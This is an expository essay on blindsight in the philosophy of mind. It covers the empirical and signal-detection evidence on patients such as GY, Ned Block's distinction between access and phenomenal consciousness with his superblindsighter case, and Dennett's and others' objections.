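# Blindsight in the philosophy of mind: Ned Block's superblindsighter and the distinction between access and experience

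## What is blindsight, and what did philosophers infer from it?

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex to respond correctly, more often than chance, to stimuli they say they do not see. This region is the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, and the damage leaves these people with a blind field, a part of the visual field in which they report seeing nothing. Philosophers were interested because blindsight seems to separate taking in information about an object from having an experience of it, which go together in ordinary sight. In 1995 the American philosopher Ned Block described an imagined patient, the superblindsighter, who simply knows certain facts about the blind field and has no visual experience of them. Daniel Dennett, who had discussed an imagined case of this kind in 1991, thought that a patient who improved far enough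 would just be seeing. Their disagreement grew out of the real cases and an argument about what consciousness is for.

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes a typical trial. The experimenter flashes a vertical line in the blind field and asks what the patient saw. The patient says, "Nothing." The experimenter then asks the patient to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, and the patient picks vertical. Over many trials, patients reliably guess right more often than chance would explain. Most of the evidence for blindsight comes from such forced-choice tests, in which the subject must pick one of a few given answers, even if only guessing.

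Pöppel, Held and Frost published the first report of blindsight in 1973. Their patients could turn their eyes on command toward a light in the blind field while insisting that they were unaware of it, according to the review *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*. A year later, Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described the patient DB and named the condition. DB's eye movements matched the light's position only weakly, but his finger pointing matched it very clearly, according to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

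The most studied blindsight patient is GY, who lost nearly all of his left primary visual cortex, and with it most of his sight to the right, after a road accident at age eight. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), the philosopher Ian Phillips cites a 1997 experiment in which GY had to say in which of two successive intervals a black disc had flashed. At two positions where he knew to expect the disc, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials, and he reported some awareness on 65% and 62%. Even if all his errors at the first position came on trials where he denied awareness, he would still have been right on 33 of every 35 of those trials.

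Block reports that some patients can detect the motion, location and orientation of a stimulus, recognise some simple forms, and shape their hand correctly to grasp an object they say they cannot see. There are also signs of colour discrimination. Phillips's survey makes these abilities look rather less like sight. The patient DB could tell X from O, but probably by the slant of the strokes. When Weiskrantz later matched the orientations of the parts, DB fell to chance, and he could not tell a straight-sided triangle from a curved-sided one. Another patient, GY, could distinguish red from blue 92% of the time when the patch came on in front of him, but he scored 48%, which is chance, when he opened his eyes after it had appeared. He seems to have been detecting a sudden change rather than a colour.

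### The glass of water

The psychologist Anthony Marcel supplied the example that philosophers remember. A thirsty blindsight patient, he wrote in 1986, will not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Marcel and the philosophers Robert Van Gulick and Owen Flanagan, among others, drew a conclusion from blindsight about the function of consciousness. Spelled out from Block's account of it, the reasoning goes like this:

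1. The patient's brain holds information about a stimulus in the blind field, since the patient's guesses about it are reliably right.
2. The patient does not use that information in reasoning, in unprompted report or in the rational control of action. The thirsty patient leaves the glass alone.
3. The patient is not conscious of the stimulus.
4. With stimuli in the sighted field, the same patient is conscious of them and does use the information.
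5. The best explanation of this difference is that consciousness makes the information usable.
6. So a function of consciousness is to make information in the brain usable in reasoning, report and rational action.

The word "rational" is needed to exclude forced guesses, which are also actions guided by the information. The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it succeeds only if step 5 gives the best explanation. Block illustrates it with a model derived from the psychologist Daniel Schacter. In the model, specialised modules, such as those for spatial layout or faces, send their results to a consciousness system, which passes them to an executive system that controls reasoning and deliberate action. Blindsight would occur if damage cut the path from the spatial module to the consciousness system but spared a direct path from the module to the systems that produce responses.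 The executive system would receive no information about the line, but the module could still influence a forced guess. Block uses the model without endorsing it, and he thinks the argument confuses two senses of "conscious", an objection the next section discusses.

Block also cautions, in a parenthesis, that Marcel's example needs some "poetic license", because patients appear to perceive too little form in the blind field to pick out a glass of water. This seriously weakens the example. If the patient's brain holds no information that a glass is there, there is nothing for consciousness to make usable, and the patient's failure to reach for the glass needs no special explanation.

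The evidence on whether patients can process form in the blind field is mixed. *Blindsight and shape perception* describes an experiment in which two patients gave the meaning of an ambiguous word such as BANK after the experimenter had briefly shown MONEY or RIVER in the blind field. The unseen word consistently biased their answers, which is hard to reconcile with DB's difficulty with triangles. But this bias falls far short of showing that a patient could recognise a glass in the blind field and decide to drink from it. The argument is stronger if it relies instead on the observation that patients rarely volunteer even the simple facts they can guess correctly.

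### Is experience really absent?

Step 3 relies on what patients say. A patient who answers "no" may have had no experience, or may have had one so faint and odd that it did not seem to merit a "yes". This difficulty can be stated precisely using signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions based on noisy evidence. The theory assumes that the visual system produces some amount of evidence on each trial. This amount varies even without a stimulus, because the nervous system is noisy, and a stimulus raises its average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages with and without a stimulus, in units of their common standard deviation. The criterion is the amount of evidence the subject requires before saying "yes". A subject can raise the criterion without becoming less sensitive.

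Suppose a subject has d′ = 1, with evidence that averages 0 on blank trials and 1 on stimulus trials and has a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. In a two-interval forced choice, the subject picks whichever interval gave more evidence. The difference between the two intervals averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the subject is right with probability Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The subject's criterion for saying "yes" doesn't affect this result. In a second test, the subject is given one interval at a time and asked whether anything was there. If the subject says "yes" only when the evidence exceeds 2, the probability of a "yes" is 1 − Φ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.16 for a stimulus and 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 0.02 for a blank. With the same signal, the subject chooses correctly 76% of the time in the first test but denies 84% of the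 stimuli in the second.

The arithmetic leaves open whether the subject experienced the evidence that fell short of the criterion, so good guessing together with denial cannot, on its own, prove that experience was absent. This is called the "problem of the criterion" in a published debate between Phillips and Block.

In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested whether a strict criterion alone could explain GY's blindsight. If it could, his sensitivity should be the same in yes/no detection and forced choice, after correcting for the factor of √2 contributed by the extra interval. They gave him both tasks with the same stimulus and estimated his sensitivity separately from his criterion. Michel and Lau report in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021) that the expected relation held in his sighted field. It failed for static stimuli in his blind field, where his sensitivity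 was significantly higher in forced choice.

Azzopardi and Cowey's *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998) compared static with moving targets. According to Brogaard and Gatzia's *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception*, the static targets were black-and-white gratings at four contrasts from 0.65 to 0.95, and GY was more sensitive in forced choice than in a yes/no task at all four. With moving targets, this difference disappeared. His criterion was close to neutral in forced choice and 1.867 in the yes/no task. On the usual convention, which measures the criterion from the midpoint between the two averages, the imaginary subject above has a criterion of 1.5, so GY was even stricter. Caution in answering could therefore account for his blindsight with moving targets, but apparently not with static ones. Yoshida and Isa's *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (2015) found the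 same advantage for forced choice in two macaques with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. Faint stimuli in the monkeys' normal field did not produce this advantage.

### Degraded sight or none

Phillips argues that blindsight is conscious vision, though severely degraded and different in kind from normal sight, and that patients fail to acknowledge it because their criterion is so strict. For the static targets, he adopts Azzopardi and Cowey's own 2001 suggestion that GY's criterion varies from trial to trial. This adds variance to yes/no answers but does not affect forced choice. If the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1 will appear as about 0.71 in the yes/no task. Phillips suggests that the criterion is unstable because GY makes no use of static stimuli in his blind field in daily life, but he admits that this part of the account is speculative.

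His positive evidence is that patients' reports changed when they were asked differently. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth told GY to press a key on seeing something, he almost never pressed for stimuli in the blind field. When they told him to press on being aware of something, he responded across substantial regions of it. Another patient, SL, first chose between "seen" and "guessed", and later used a four-step scale that included "weak experience". Some of what she had classed as guessing turned out to cover weak experience, and when she reported no experience at all, her choices were no better than chance. She did not claim awareness indiscriminately either. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* records that in the orientation task she reported no experience on 98.75% of blank trials. GY has described moving stimuli as a black shadow on a black background.

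Michel and Lau accept that patients are aware of some stimuli but deny that this awareness explains the performance. A patient cannot judge whether a line was vertical from a vague impression that something happened, so an experience that lacks the relevant feature does not explain a correct answer. They note that SL was at chance in four of five tasks while reporting awareness on more than half of the trials.

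Their best evidence is a 2011 experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker stimuli in his sighted field until he did equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in either field, which counts against general timidity, though his bets matched his accuracy less closely in the blind field. Phillips replies that equal scores need not mean equal vision, since a colour-blind driver can read a traffic light by the position of the lamp, and a driver who cannot perceive shape can read it by colour. This is a fair objection, because the gap in reported awareness shows that something besides sensitivity differs between the fields, but not whether it is the presence of experience or its character.

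Michel and Lau also question whether a criterion always reflects how a person chooses to answer. They propose that there is also a perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which there is no experience. Neurons that respond to elephants fire occasionally in everyone, yet people do not have faint experiences of elephants. If damage has left GY's sensory activity below that level, his strict answers are accurate. His unstable criterion would then be a symptom of missing experience, because he would have no experience to base his answers on. Phillips objects that this adds a second mechanism when one would be enough. Michel and Lau respond by citing perceptual illusions that shift the measured criterion and clearly change how things look.

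Brogaard and Gatzia answer Phillips more briefly, arguing that forced choice already controls for the criterion. This misses his point. Forced choice measures sensitivity cleanly, but the evidence that GY is unaware comes from his reports, which still depend on a criterion.

Two recent studies bear on the dispute. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, looked for signs of awareness in pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements. All eight of their patients reported at least occasional awareness in the blind field. Four reported it on more than a tenth of trials, and all four showed the eye responses, as did one of the other four. This slightly supports Phillips, suggesting that a complete lack of awareness in the blind field may be uncommon. But in the main task, patients pressed a key when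 they perceived a target and were not asked to guess about targets they denied perceiving. The four who rarely reported awareness did not perform this task successfully, so the study identified nobody who combined good performance with no awareness.

Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, trained mice to run to a target on the left or right, or to a central target when no side target appeared. After losing the left primary visual cortex, the mice mostly ignored a target on the right if the central one was also present. When the right-hand target appeared alone, they ran to the right more often than they did on trials with no target. Eight of the 14 mice classified as blind showed this pattern individually. Dimming the right-hand target for intact mice did not reproduce the pattern. These mice also chose the centre when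 both targets appeared, but they could not tell a lone dim target from no target. This is evidence against the idea that the damage merely makes things fainter. But Phillips's hypothesis is that the damage makes vision different in kind, which dimming does not imitate, and mice cannot report what they experience.

The dispute remains open. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, a recent review, sets out the degraded-vision reading without denying that real blindsight is possible, while Michel, Morales and colleagues, including Block, still treat blindsight as a deficit of awareness in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (2024). Both camps accept that many patients have some awareness of some stimuli, especially fast-moving ones. They disagree about a small set of cases, chiefly those with static or low-contrast stimuli, in which patients perform far better than their reported awareness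 would suggest. Nobody has shown that experience is wholly absent in these cases, so step 3 of the glass-of-water argument is a contested hypothesis. Much of the human evidence for it comes from GY, who has taken part in these experiments since his early twenties and, Phillips notes, reads the papers about himself.

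## How does Block separate access from experience, and what is a superblindsighter?

Block assumes, as blindsight patients report, that they have no experience of stimuli in the blind field, though his objection to the glass-of-water argument does not depend on this. He objects that people use the word "consciousness" for two different properties, and that the argument attributes the function of one to the other.

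### Phenomenal and access consciousness

Phenomenal consciousness is experience. Block says that he cannot define it without circularity, and that all anyone can do is point to it. He first does this with near-synonyms, saying that a state is phenomenally conscious if it has experiential properties, which together make up what it is like to be in that state. He then gives the examples of seeing, hearing, smelling, tasting and being in pain, and adds thoughts, desires and emotions.

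Pointing to examples of consciousness can fail to distinguish experience from access. The philosopher John Searle identified consciousness as the states of awareness that begin when a person wakes and last until dreamless sleep or coma. Block objects that this description fits both experience and access equally well, because people who are awake normally have experiences and can also use what they perceive in reasoning and action, while people in a coma normally do neither.

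Block's controversial claim is that experiential properties are distinct from any property of thinking, representing or functioning. He assumes that functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in the system, is false of experience. He does not deny that experiences carry information. For example, hearing a sound from the left feels different from hearing it from the right.

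Access consciousness concerns what a person can do with the content of a state. A state is access-conscious if, because the person is in it, a representation of its content is

1. ready for use as a premise in reasoning,
2. ready for the rational control of action, and
3. ready for the rational control of speech.

The three conditions together are enough, but Block does not require the third, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees and other animals without language have access-conscious states. Speech is still often the best practical evidence of access. "Rational" means only that the creature uses the content in whatever reasoning it can do, even if it reasons badly. Forced guesses still do not count as access. Information about an X influences the patient's guess, but he cannot reason from it until he has heard and believed his own answer, and by then he is in a new state. Block admits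 that other notions of access would include such guesses.

"Ready" stands for Block's word "poised", meaning on the verge of use. Someone who learned at school that the sun is 93 million miles away may not have thought about it for years. They can retrieve the belief, but it is dormant and so not poised. In Stoljar's perceptual example from *In Praise of Poise*, seeing a Tintin book on the floor disposes him to reach for it if he wants it, but he is not yet poised to reach.

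Block later gave up the word "poised". Tyler Burge had described someone who imagines a rainy night in Salisbury while working unconsciously on a philosophical problem. The philosophical thoughts could be fully available for reasoning without being conscious. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, his 2002 revision of the paper, Block instead requires that a representation be "broadcast for free use in reasoning" and for direct rational control of action. Broadcasting happens at a time, as experience does, whereas being poised is only a disposition. Stoljar replies that the unconscious thoughts in Burge's example could be broadcast too. He would keep "poised" and add that the readiness must be grounded in attention.

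### The fallacy

If blindsight patients experience nothing in the blind field, they lack both phenomenal and access consciousness of the stimulus. The missing access is enough to explain why the thirsty patient doesn't reach for the glass. The patient cannot use visual information in reasoning or deliberate action if it never reaches the systems that control them. This explanation is obvious and doesn't involve experience. Block argues that the fallacy is to observe that "consciousness" is missing, without asking which kind, and conclude that experience has the function of making information usable.

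Block compares this to a confusion in seventeenth-century physics. Experimenters in Florence used a single term, roughly "degree of heat", for both heat and temperature. When they compared two heat sources, one came out hotter if they tested whether each could melt paraffin, but the other came out hotter if they measured how much ice each could melt.

Block allows that missing experience may cause the missing access, calling this "a bold hypothesis, not a fallacy". Access might equally produce experience, or some third thing might produce both. Someone who distinguishes the two properties can gather evidence for any of these hypotheses, but the glass-of-water argument reached its conclusion without such evidence. The argument would be no stronger if Phillips were right that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. The patient would then have experience but lack access, so we could not infer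 what experience does from the patient's inaction unless someone showed that degraded experience makes information less usable.

Atkinson and Davies (1995), in *Consciousness without conflation*, doubt that the psychologists were so confused. They point out that being ready to report a pain is a disposition, so it is natural to ask what grounds it, as chemical structure grounds the solubility of sugar. The everyday answer is that people can report a pain because they feel it. If experience grounds access, damage could cut the links needed for access and leave experience without it, but there should be no access without experience. Block replies that the same thought can be accessible at one time and not at another, depending on which pathways are open elsewhere in the system. Experience might also be close to the mechanisms of reasoning without its felt quality having any effect. The everyday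 view is a reasonable hypothesis and makes the psychologists' reasoning more plausible, but Atkinson and Davies agree that the joint absence of experience and access is not enough to establish that view.

### From guessing to just knowing

An ordinary blindsight patient lacks both access and experience, and so cannot show that they are distinct. Block therefore imagines a patient who has been trained to prompt himself, so that he can guess without being asked.

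Self-prompting alone would not give the patient access to the information, because he might still have to guess, notice his guess and then believe it. But in Block's description, the information "simply pops into his thoughts", the way the solution to a problem can, or the way some people just know the time or which way is north. The patient says that there is a horizontal line in his blind field, but that he does not actually see it.

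This person, the superblindsighter, can also compare his sighted and blind fields. There is something it is like for him to see an X on the sighted side, but he says there is nothing it is like when one appears on the blind side, and he just knows it is there. Block asks the reader to accept this report, as he did with the reports of real patients. If the report is correct, the content that there is an X is access-conscious in him without being phenomenally conscious.

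The claim is about the state of the patient's visual system that carries the information. Block accepts that the thought this state gives rise to is conscious in both senses. He calls the superblindsighter "a very limited partial zombie", a person who has experience in general but lacks it for some states that function as conscious ones do. The patient needs only whatever allows a real patient to tell an X from an O, and need not recognise objects or direct his attention around the blind field. Block claims only that such a patient is conceivable, and as far as he knew, none existed.

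### Three grades of access

A functionalist might object that the superblindsighter does not have full access either, because he can do much less with his blind field than a sighted person can with the same region. Block addresses this in an endnote, where he distinguishes poor, medium and high-quality access. He also imagines a super-duper-blindsighter, whose blind field works as well as sight, except that the patient regards the two fields differently. The table compares Block's view with that of a functionalist who identifies experience with high-quality access.

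| Subject | Access to the stimulus | Experience of it, for Block | Experience of it, for the functionalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blindsight patient | Poor: guesses from a few options | None (assumed) | None |
| Superblindsighter | Medium: simple facts come to mind unprompted | None | None |
| Super-duper-blindsighter | High: works as well as sight | None | Present |
| Sighted person | High | Present | Present |

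The two views differ only over the super-duper-blindsighter, an idea that some philosophers, including Dennett, would regard as incoherent. Block can avoid that dispute by basing his case on the more limited superblindsighter, because a functionalist can agree that this patient has access of a sort and no experience.

Block accepts that functionalists can read the superblindsighter case as showing only that a person can have some access without having more, or one kind of information processing without another. The case can therefore help to expose the fallacy, because doing so requires only that access and experience be different, but it cannot show that experience is more than a function.

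Block says the question of whether medium access counts as access is "merely verbal", but the answer affects his superblindsighter example. In the 2002 revision, he excludes the ordinary patient's guesses because he wants a notion of access that mirrors experience, which should not include states that lack it. The same reasoning would exclude the superblindsighter's blind-field states, and the superblindsighter would then no longer be an example of access without experience. Block could reply that raising the standard merely to exclude an imaginary patient would be ad hoc. That is a fair reply, but the example then depends on there being a principled reason to distinguish guessing from just knowing.

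### Three models of how experience and access are connected

Even if a superblindsighter is conceivable, the human brain may be unable to produce one. Block compares three models of the brain, which have different implications for whether it could.

In the gateway model, derived from Schacter, perceptual information can reach the executive system only through the system for experience. Experience then has exactly the function attributed to it in the glass-of-water argument. A superblindsighter could not have a brain of this design, so finding a superblindsighter would count against the model.

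Under the "collapse hypothesis", the system for experience and the executive system are the same. A superblindsighter is again impossible, because a person would experience any information that reached the executive system. Block thinks there is already evidence against this model. The solution to a hard problem sometimes comes to mind after reasoning that the person neither experienced nor could have reported. If the executive system did that reasoning, then some of its activity occurs without experience. A defender could still say that a different system did the reasoning.

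Block's remaining model reverses the order of the gateway model. Information reaches the executive system first and the system for experience afterwards, so experience is a by-product with no role in controlling thought or action. A superblindsighter should be possible on this model, because damage to the path between the two systems could remove the experience and leave the information as usable as before. Block allows for an exception if experience depends so tightly on information processing that the same processing always brings the same experience, because there would then be no path to damage.

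The apparent absence of superblindsighters suggested to Block that experience and access are closely related, and that experience may somehow grease "the wheels of accessibility". But their absence is weak evidence against the by-product model. Blindsight patients have damage to the primary visual cortex, which disrupts visual processing near its start. The by-product model predicts superblindsight from damage much later in processing, so it would not lead us to expect superblindsight in these patients.

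The neuropsychologist Martha Farah drew another conclusion from the absence of actual superblindsighters. She argued that if the brain had a separate module for experience, damage could bypass it and leave perception otherwise normal. Since blindsight is always degraded, she concluded that there is probably no such module. Block replies that she assumes the module would do almost nothing except add experience. He compares experience to the water in a hydraulic computer. An electrical computer could perform the same calculations without water, but draining the hydraulic one would stop it. Experience might likewise be necessary for access in human brains, even if some other system could have access without it. Block can therefore hold both that a superblindsighter is conceivable and that one may never exist.

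### Does the patient have access to the perceptual state, or only to a thought?

Kobes (1995) argues in *Access and what it is like*, a commentary published with Block's paper, that the superblindsighter is not even a conceivable case of access without experience. The patient can reason from the fact that there is an X because he has the thought that there is an X. The state of his visual system makes that content usable only by causing the thought. Block says in his notes that a state is not access-conscious if it can make its content usable only through another state. The thought is therefore conscious in both senses and the visual state in neither, so neither is a case of access without experience.

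Block replies that the visual state would not be access-conscious if it had its effects only through that one thought, but he asks why it should be so limited. An access-conscious perceptual content would be freely available for use in thinking. On this view, Kobes misdescribes the patient by leaving out most of what the visual state can do.

The reply is consistent, but it fits poorly with how Block introduced the patient. Information that "pops into his thoughts" sounds like a thought with a hidden cause, and Block's comparisons also suggest this. Block himself says that when the solution to a problem comes to mind, the intermediate reasoning was not access-conscious. Someone who just knows the time presumably has access only to the result of the internal process that tracks it, not to the process itself. If the superblindsighter is like these people, Kobes is right about him.

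Block needs a patient whose visual state can contribute directly to several activities. Suppose the state represents only that a line is horizontal. Depending on his task, the patient should be able to turn his hand to match the line, compare its slant with that of a line he sees, or infer that a shelf is level, without first needing the thought "there is a horizontal line" to come to mind. He would still know very little about his blind field, so he need not be a super-duper-blindsighter. Block's 2002 wording, which requires free use and *direct* control, describes him better than the image of facts popping into his mind.

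Kobes cannot insist that a state is inaccessible whenever a person has to form a thought before reasoning from it. People usually form thoughts about what they see before they reason about it, yet ordinary visual states still count as accessible. The objection succeeds against the patient as Block first described him, but not against this amended version.

Kauffmann (2004) also denies that superblindsight is access without experience. He would exclude "weak dispositional states" from access consciousness and suggests replacing Block's notion with a person's reflective awareness of a state that is already phenomenally conscious. That would rule out the superblindsighter by definition. It would also defeat Block's purpose, which was to describe the availability of information without assuming experience.

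### Two kinds of consciousness, or two conditions for it?

In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* (2025), Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues object to the distinction at a more basic level. They argue that phenomenality and access are two necessary conditions of consciousness, not two kinds of it. On their view, a content is conscious only if its format could give it a felt quality, which makes it "potentially phenomenal", and other brain systems have access to it. Anything that meets only one condition is unconscious, so they class superblindsight as unconscious processing.

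Mudrik and colleagues aim to reconcile two groups of theories. Sensory theories locate consciousness in the way sensory areas organise information, while cognitive theories locate it in the mechanisms that make information available to the rest of the brain. If consciousness requires both, each group may have described half of it. They cite a precedent in colour vision, where two rival theories turned out to describe different stages of one process.

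Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction* (2026), defends Block's distinction, although he disagrees with Block about real blindsight patients. He points out that the distinction is easy to restate in terms of conditions. A state meets the phenomenal condition if there is something it is like to be in it, and the access condition if its content is available for reasoning, action and report. Block's claim is that a state could meet one condition without meeting the other. Mudrik and colleagues accept that the two concepts differ, so it is hard to see where the conceptual confusion lies.

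Phillips also argues that they have changed the subject. Their phenomenal condition explains why an experience feels one way and not another, and their access condition explains why there is any experience at all. Uriah Kriegel had already drawn that distinction, which differs from Block's. Phillips calls the proposal "a partisan coup". Theorists who believe that experience can occur without access will reject the new definition, and a definition cannot prove them wrong.

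Phillips has the stronger argument about the superblindsighter. Calling the patient's blind-field state unconscious doesn't change the description of him, since he still uses the information and still says that there is nothing it is like to have it. The proposal does raise a fair question about whether access without experience should be called consciousness, which Searle and Burge had raised earlier about zombies. Block answers that access can be a kind of consciousness even if it depends on a background of experience, just as a parquet floor is a floor although it needs another floor beneath it. The superblindsighter has that background, since he sees normally in the rest of his visual field.

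Block's distinction is also still needed for thinking about function, even with the new vocabulary. Mudrik and colleagues hold that consciousness has functions because access does, but they allow that these functions may depend entirely on access and not on how anything feels. The glass-of-water argument does not account for this possibility.

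## Could someone learn so much at a glance and experience nothing?

Block's superblindsighter knows only a few simple facts about his blind field. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett had already imagined a patient who starts with the same kind of damage and learns far more. He begins with the fact that blindsight patients need a cue, which he thinks philosophers had overlooked. The experimenter tells the patient to guess whenever a tone sounds, and without the tone the patient does not respond.

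Dennett thinks this is partly why people believe blindsight patients who say they see nothing. He compares these patients with people with hysterical blindness, who sincerely say they are blind although doctors can find nothing wrong with their eyes or brains. When people with hysterical blindness guess what is in front of them, they typically do worse than chance, so they must be using visual information. They also use it without a cue, for instance to find chairs to bump into. Dennett argues that we would be just as suspicious of a supposed blindsight patient who kept remarking, at the right moments, that a light had probably just flashed in her blind field.

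### Training a patient to do without cues

Dennett then asks what would happen if experimenters tried to train a blindsight patient. They would first tell him after each forced choice whether he was right, until his guesses were as accurate as they could get. Then they would stop cueing him to guess and ask him to "guess when to guess", still with feedback. They could also lend him equipment that signals when visual information has reached his brain, and take it away once he could detect this himself. Dennett does not predict whether the training would work. If it did, the patient could plan actions that depended on events in his blind field, such as pressing a button whenever a light came on there. We normally assume that people can do this only with events they are conscious of.

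Dennett asked people whether such a patient would be conscious of the light, and their answers were mixed. He cites the patient DB as a similar real case. When a light moved slowly across DB's blind field, he could guess whether it was moving vertically or horizontally, but he denied being aware of any motion. When it moved faster, he described the motion without a cue, copied it with his hand and insisted that he was conscious of it. This is weak evidence about training, because DB had not learned anything between the two conditions. The faster light was a stronger stimulus, and he may have been reporting an experience it gave him.

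Dennett's fictional critic, Otto, objects that the trained patient would be conscious only of his guesses and not of the light. Dennett agrees that the connection between a guess and the thing guessed about is weak. He illustrates a stronger one with Hide the Thimble, a game in which children look for a thimble placed in plain view. One child, Betsy, may stare straight at the thimble without noticing it, even though a scientist could locate it from information in her visual system. She sees it only when she picks it out from its surroundings. She can then keep track of it, check it again and act on what she has seen. Dennett thinks being conscious of the thimble consists in this kind of continuing, self-correcting contact.

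Training can also produce such contact. Apprentice piano tuners have to listen for "beats", the interference between two strings that are slightly out of tune. At first most of them hear only an unpleasant sound, but with practice they learn to pick out the beats and say their experience has changed. Dennett suggests that training could strengthen a blindsight patient's contact with stimuli in the same way, until the patient said he was conscious of them and other people believed him.

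Otto replies that this still would not be like seeing. Brogaard and Gatzia argue similarly that any awareness real patients have of the blind field is indirect and lacks the character of conscious vision. Dennett responds with the example of a device for blind people that Paul Bach-y-Rita described in 1972. A small camera on a pair of glasses sent a coarse picture, 16 by 16 or 20 by 20 black-and-white points, to a pad that tingled against the wearer's back or belly. After a few hours of training, wearers could learn to read signs and recognise objects, and even faces. They stopped noticing the tingling unless they attended to it. When an experimenter zoomed the lens without warning, one wearer lurched backwards and raised his arms to protect his head.

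It is unclear whether these people were seeing. Two blind students used the device to look at photographs of nude women and could describe much of what was in them, but they were disturbed to find that the pictures gave them no pleasure. Dennett thinks the slow flow of information explains some of what was missing, since even trained users took eight to fifteen seconds to make some simple identifications. He suggests that blindsight patients likewise learn so little from the blind field that we should not expect blindsight to be much like seeing.

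Finally, Dennett imagines a patient for whom guessing without cues is second nature. He is good at Hide the Thimble, and his guesses have become enormously faster and more detailed. He reads the newspaper and laughs at the comics. Dennett thinks he would be more likely to say that this is very much like seeing than to say that he sees nothing and is just guessing, or that he has rapid presentiments that are not like seeing.

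In a 1995 commentary on Block's paper, Dennett stated his conclusion more firmly than he had in the book. He wrote that training a patient to cue himself would restore his consciousness of events in the blind field, and that this vision would then differ from normal vision only in having poorer content.

### Making the two fields equal

Dennett's main complaint in the commentary is that Block's comparison is unfair. The superblindsighter can presumably see the size, colour, typeface and background of an X on his sighted side, but on his blind side he knows only that it is an X and not an O. Dennett thinks this difference in richness of content would be enough to make the patient say that there is something it is like to detect the first X and nothing it is like to detect the second. To show that experience is a further difference, Block has to make the content equally rich in both fields.

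Dennett does not quantify richness, but one simple measure is the number of possibilities that a perception allows someone to distinguish. If there are N equally likely possibilities, identifying the right one provides log₂ N bits of information. Telling an X from an O provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Suppose someone can identify any of 26 letters in 8 colours, 4 typefaces and 4 sizes. There are 26 × 8 × 4 × 4 = 3,328 combinations, so identifying one provides log₂ 3,328 ≈ 11.7 bits. We learn much more than that from an ordinary glance. Errors reduce the amount, so if a patient is right on 90% of X-or-O trials, with errors equally likely in both directions, each answer provides only about 0.53 bits.

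Forced choice also limits these numbers, because an answer to a question with two options cannot convey more than one bit, even if the subject has perfect sight. To compare the richness of the two fields, experimenters would need to ask many different questions about each stimulus or let the patient describe it freely.

The table shows the possible combinations. Dennett proposes the two in which the fields are equal. In his reply, Block adds the one in which the blind field is richer.

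| | Sighted field: rich content | Sighted field: poor content |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind field: poor content** | Block's superblindsighter. The difference in content might explain why he describes the fields differently. | Dennett's test: the patient can tell only an X from an O on either side. |
| **Blind field: rich content** | Dennett's test: the patient can describe a letter in detail on either side. | Block's near-blind patient: the sighted field provides less information than the blind one. |

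For the case where both visual fields provide rich information, Dennett describes a bright orange italic X about two inches high, on a blue-green background, with a grey smudge on one arm. He asks whether we would believe someone who learned all this effortlessly from a glance but denied any visual experience. He would suspect "lexical amnesia or madness". If both fields provide little information, he thinks most people would be baffled by a patient who claimed to experience the X on one side but not the other, while learning exactly the same thing from both.

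Dennett had tried out a similar example in *Living on the Edge* (1993), a reply to critics. He imagines someone saying that it has suddenly occurred to him that there is a crumpled piece of paper on the floor, shaped from this angle like a sleeping kitten, with the sun glinting off its edges, but that there is nothing visual about this, since he is blind. Dennett admits that he can imagine wanting to say such a thing himself, and even giving up his theory as a result. But he hopes he would also consider that he might be deluded about having lost something. He says that he has no conclusive a priori argument against visual function without visual experience, only a plausible alternative account. This is more modest than his claim two years later that Block's distinction is "bogus", and the examples justify only the more modest position, because our disbelief might only reflect that everyone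 we know of who gets this much information at a glance also has visual experience.

### Taking the patient's word

Dennett also objects to how Block decides what the superblindsighter experiences. Block relies on the patient's report, but the ability to report something is the best test of access. Dennett argues that Block's only evidence about experience is therefore a test of access, and concludes that the idea of consciousness independent of access is incoherent. Block also gives the example of a solution that suddenly comes to mind, and says that the reasoning behind it was not experienced. Dennett similarly asks how Block could know this.

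The conclusion does not follow. A doctor may have only a patient's word to go on in deciding whether the patient has a headache, but that does not make the headache a report. Block also doesn't treat the ability to report the X as proof of experiencing it. If he did, he would have to conclude that the superblindsighter experiences the X, since the superblindsighter reports it unprompted. Block relies instead on the superblindsighter's report that he doesn't see what he knows to be there.

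The superblindsighter's report that he has no visual experience in his blind field could still be wrong. Block can stipulate that an imaginary patient's report is correct, because he only wants to show that such a patient is conceivable, but he could not do this with a real patient. If a real patient had rich and effortless knowledge of what was in his blind field, his denial of experience would conflict with nearly everything else he said and did, and Block does not say what further evidence could show that the denial was true.

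### Little information with experience, and more without

Dennett, Farah and the philosopher David Armstrong all connected experience with detailed or high-quality information, and Block answered them together. His simplest counterexample is that people can tell a few degrees of light and dark with their eyes closed, which is all some legally blind people can do with their eyes open. They get very little information, but they still have an experience. Block also says that taste and orgasm are no less experiences than sight, though they may convey less information.

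Noticing light through closed eyelids is a particularly awkward case for Dennett, who says that the poverty of the superblindsighter's information would explain why there is nothing it is like to have it. Someone who can distinguish, say, four levels of brightness with their eyes closed gets 2 bits of information, close to the superblindsighter's 1 bit about the X. There is still something it is like to notice the light, so poverty of content cannot be the whole explanation.

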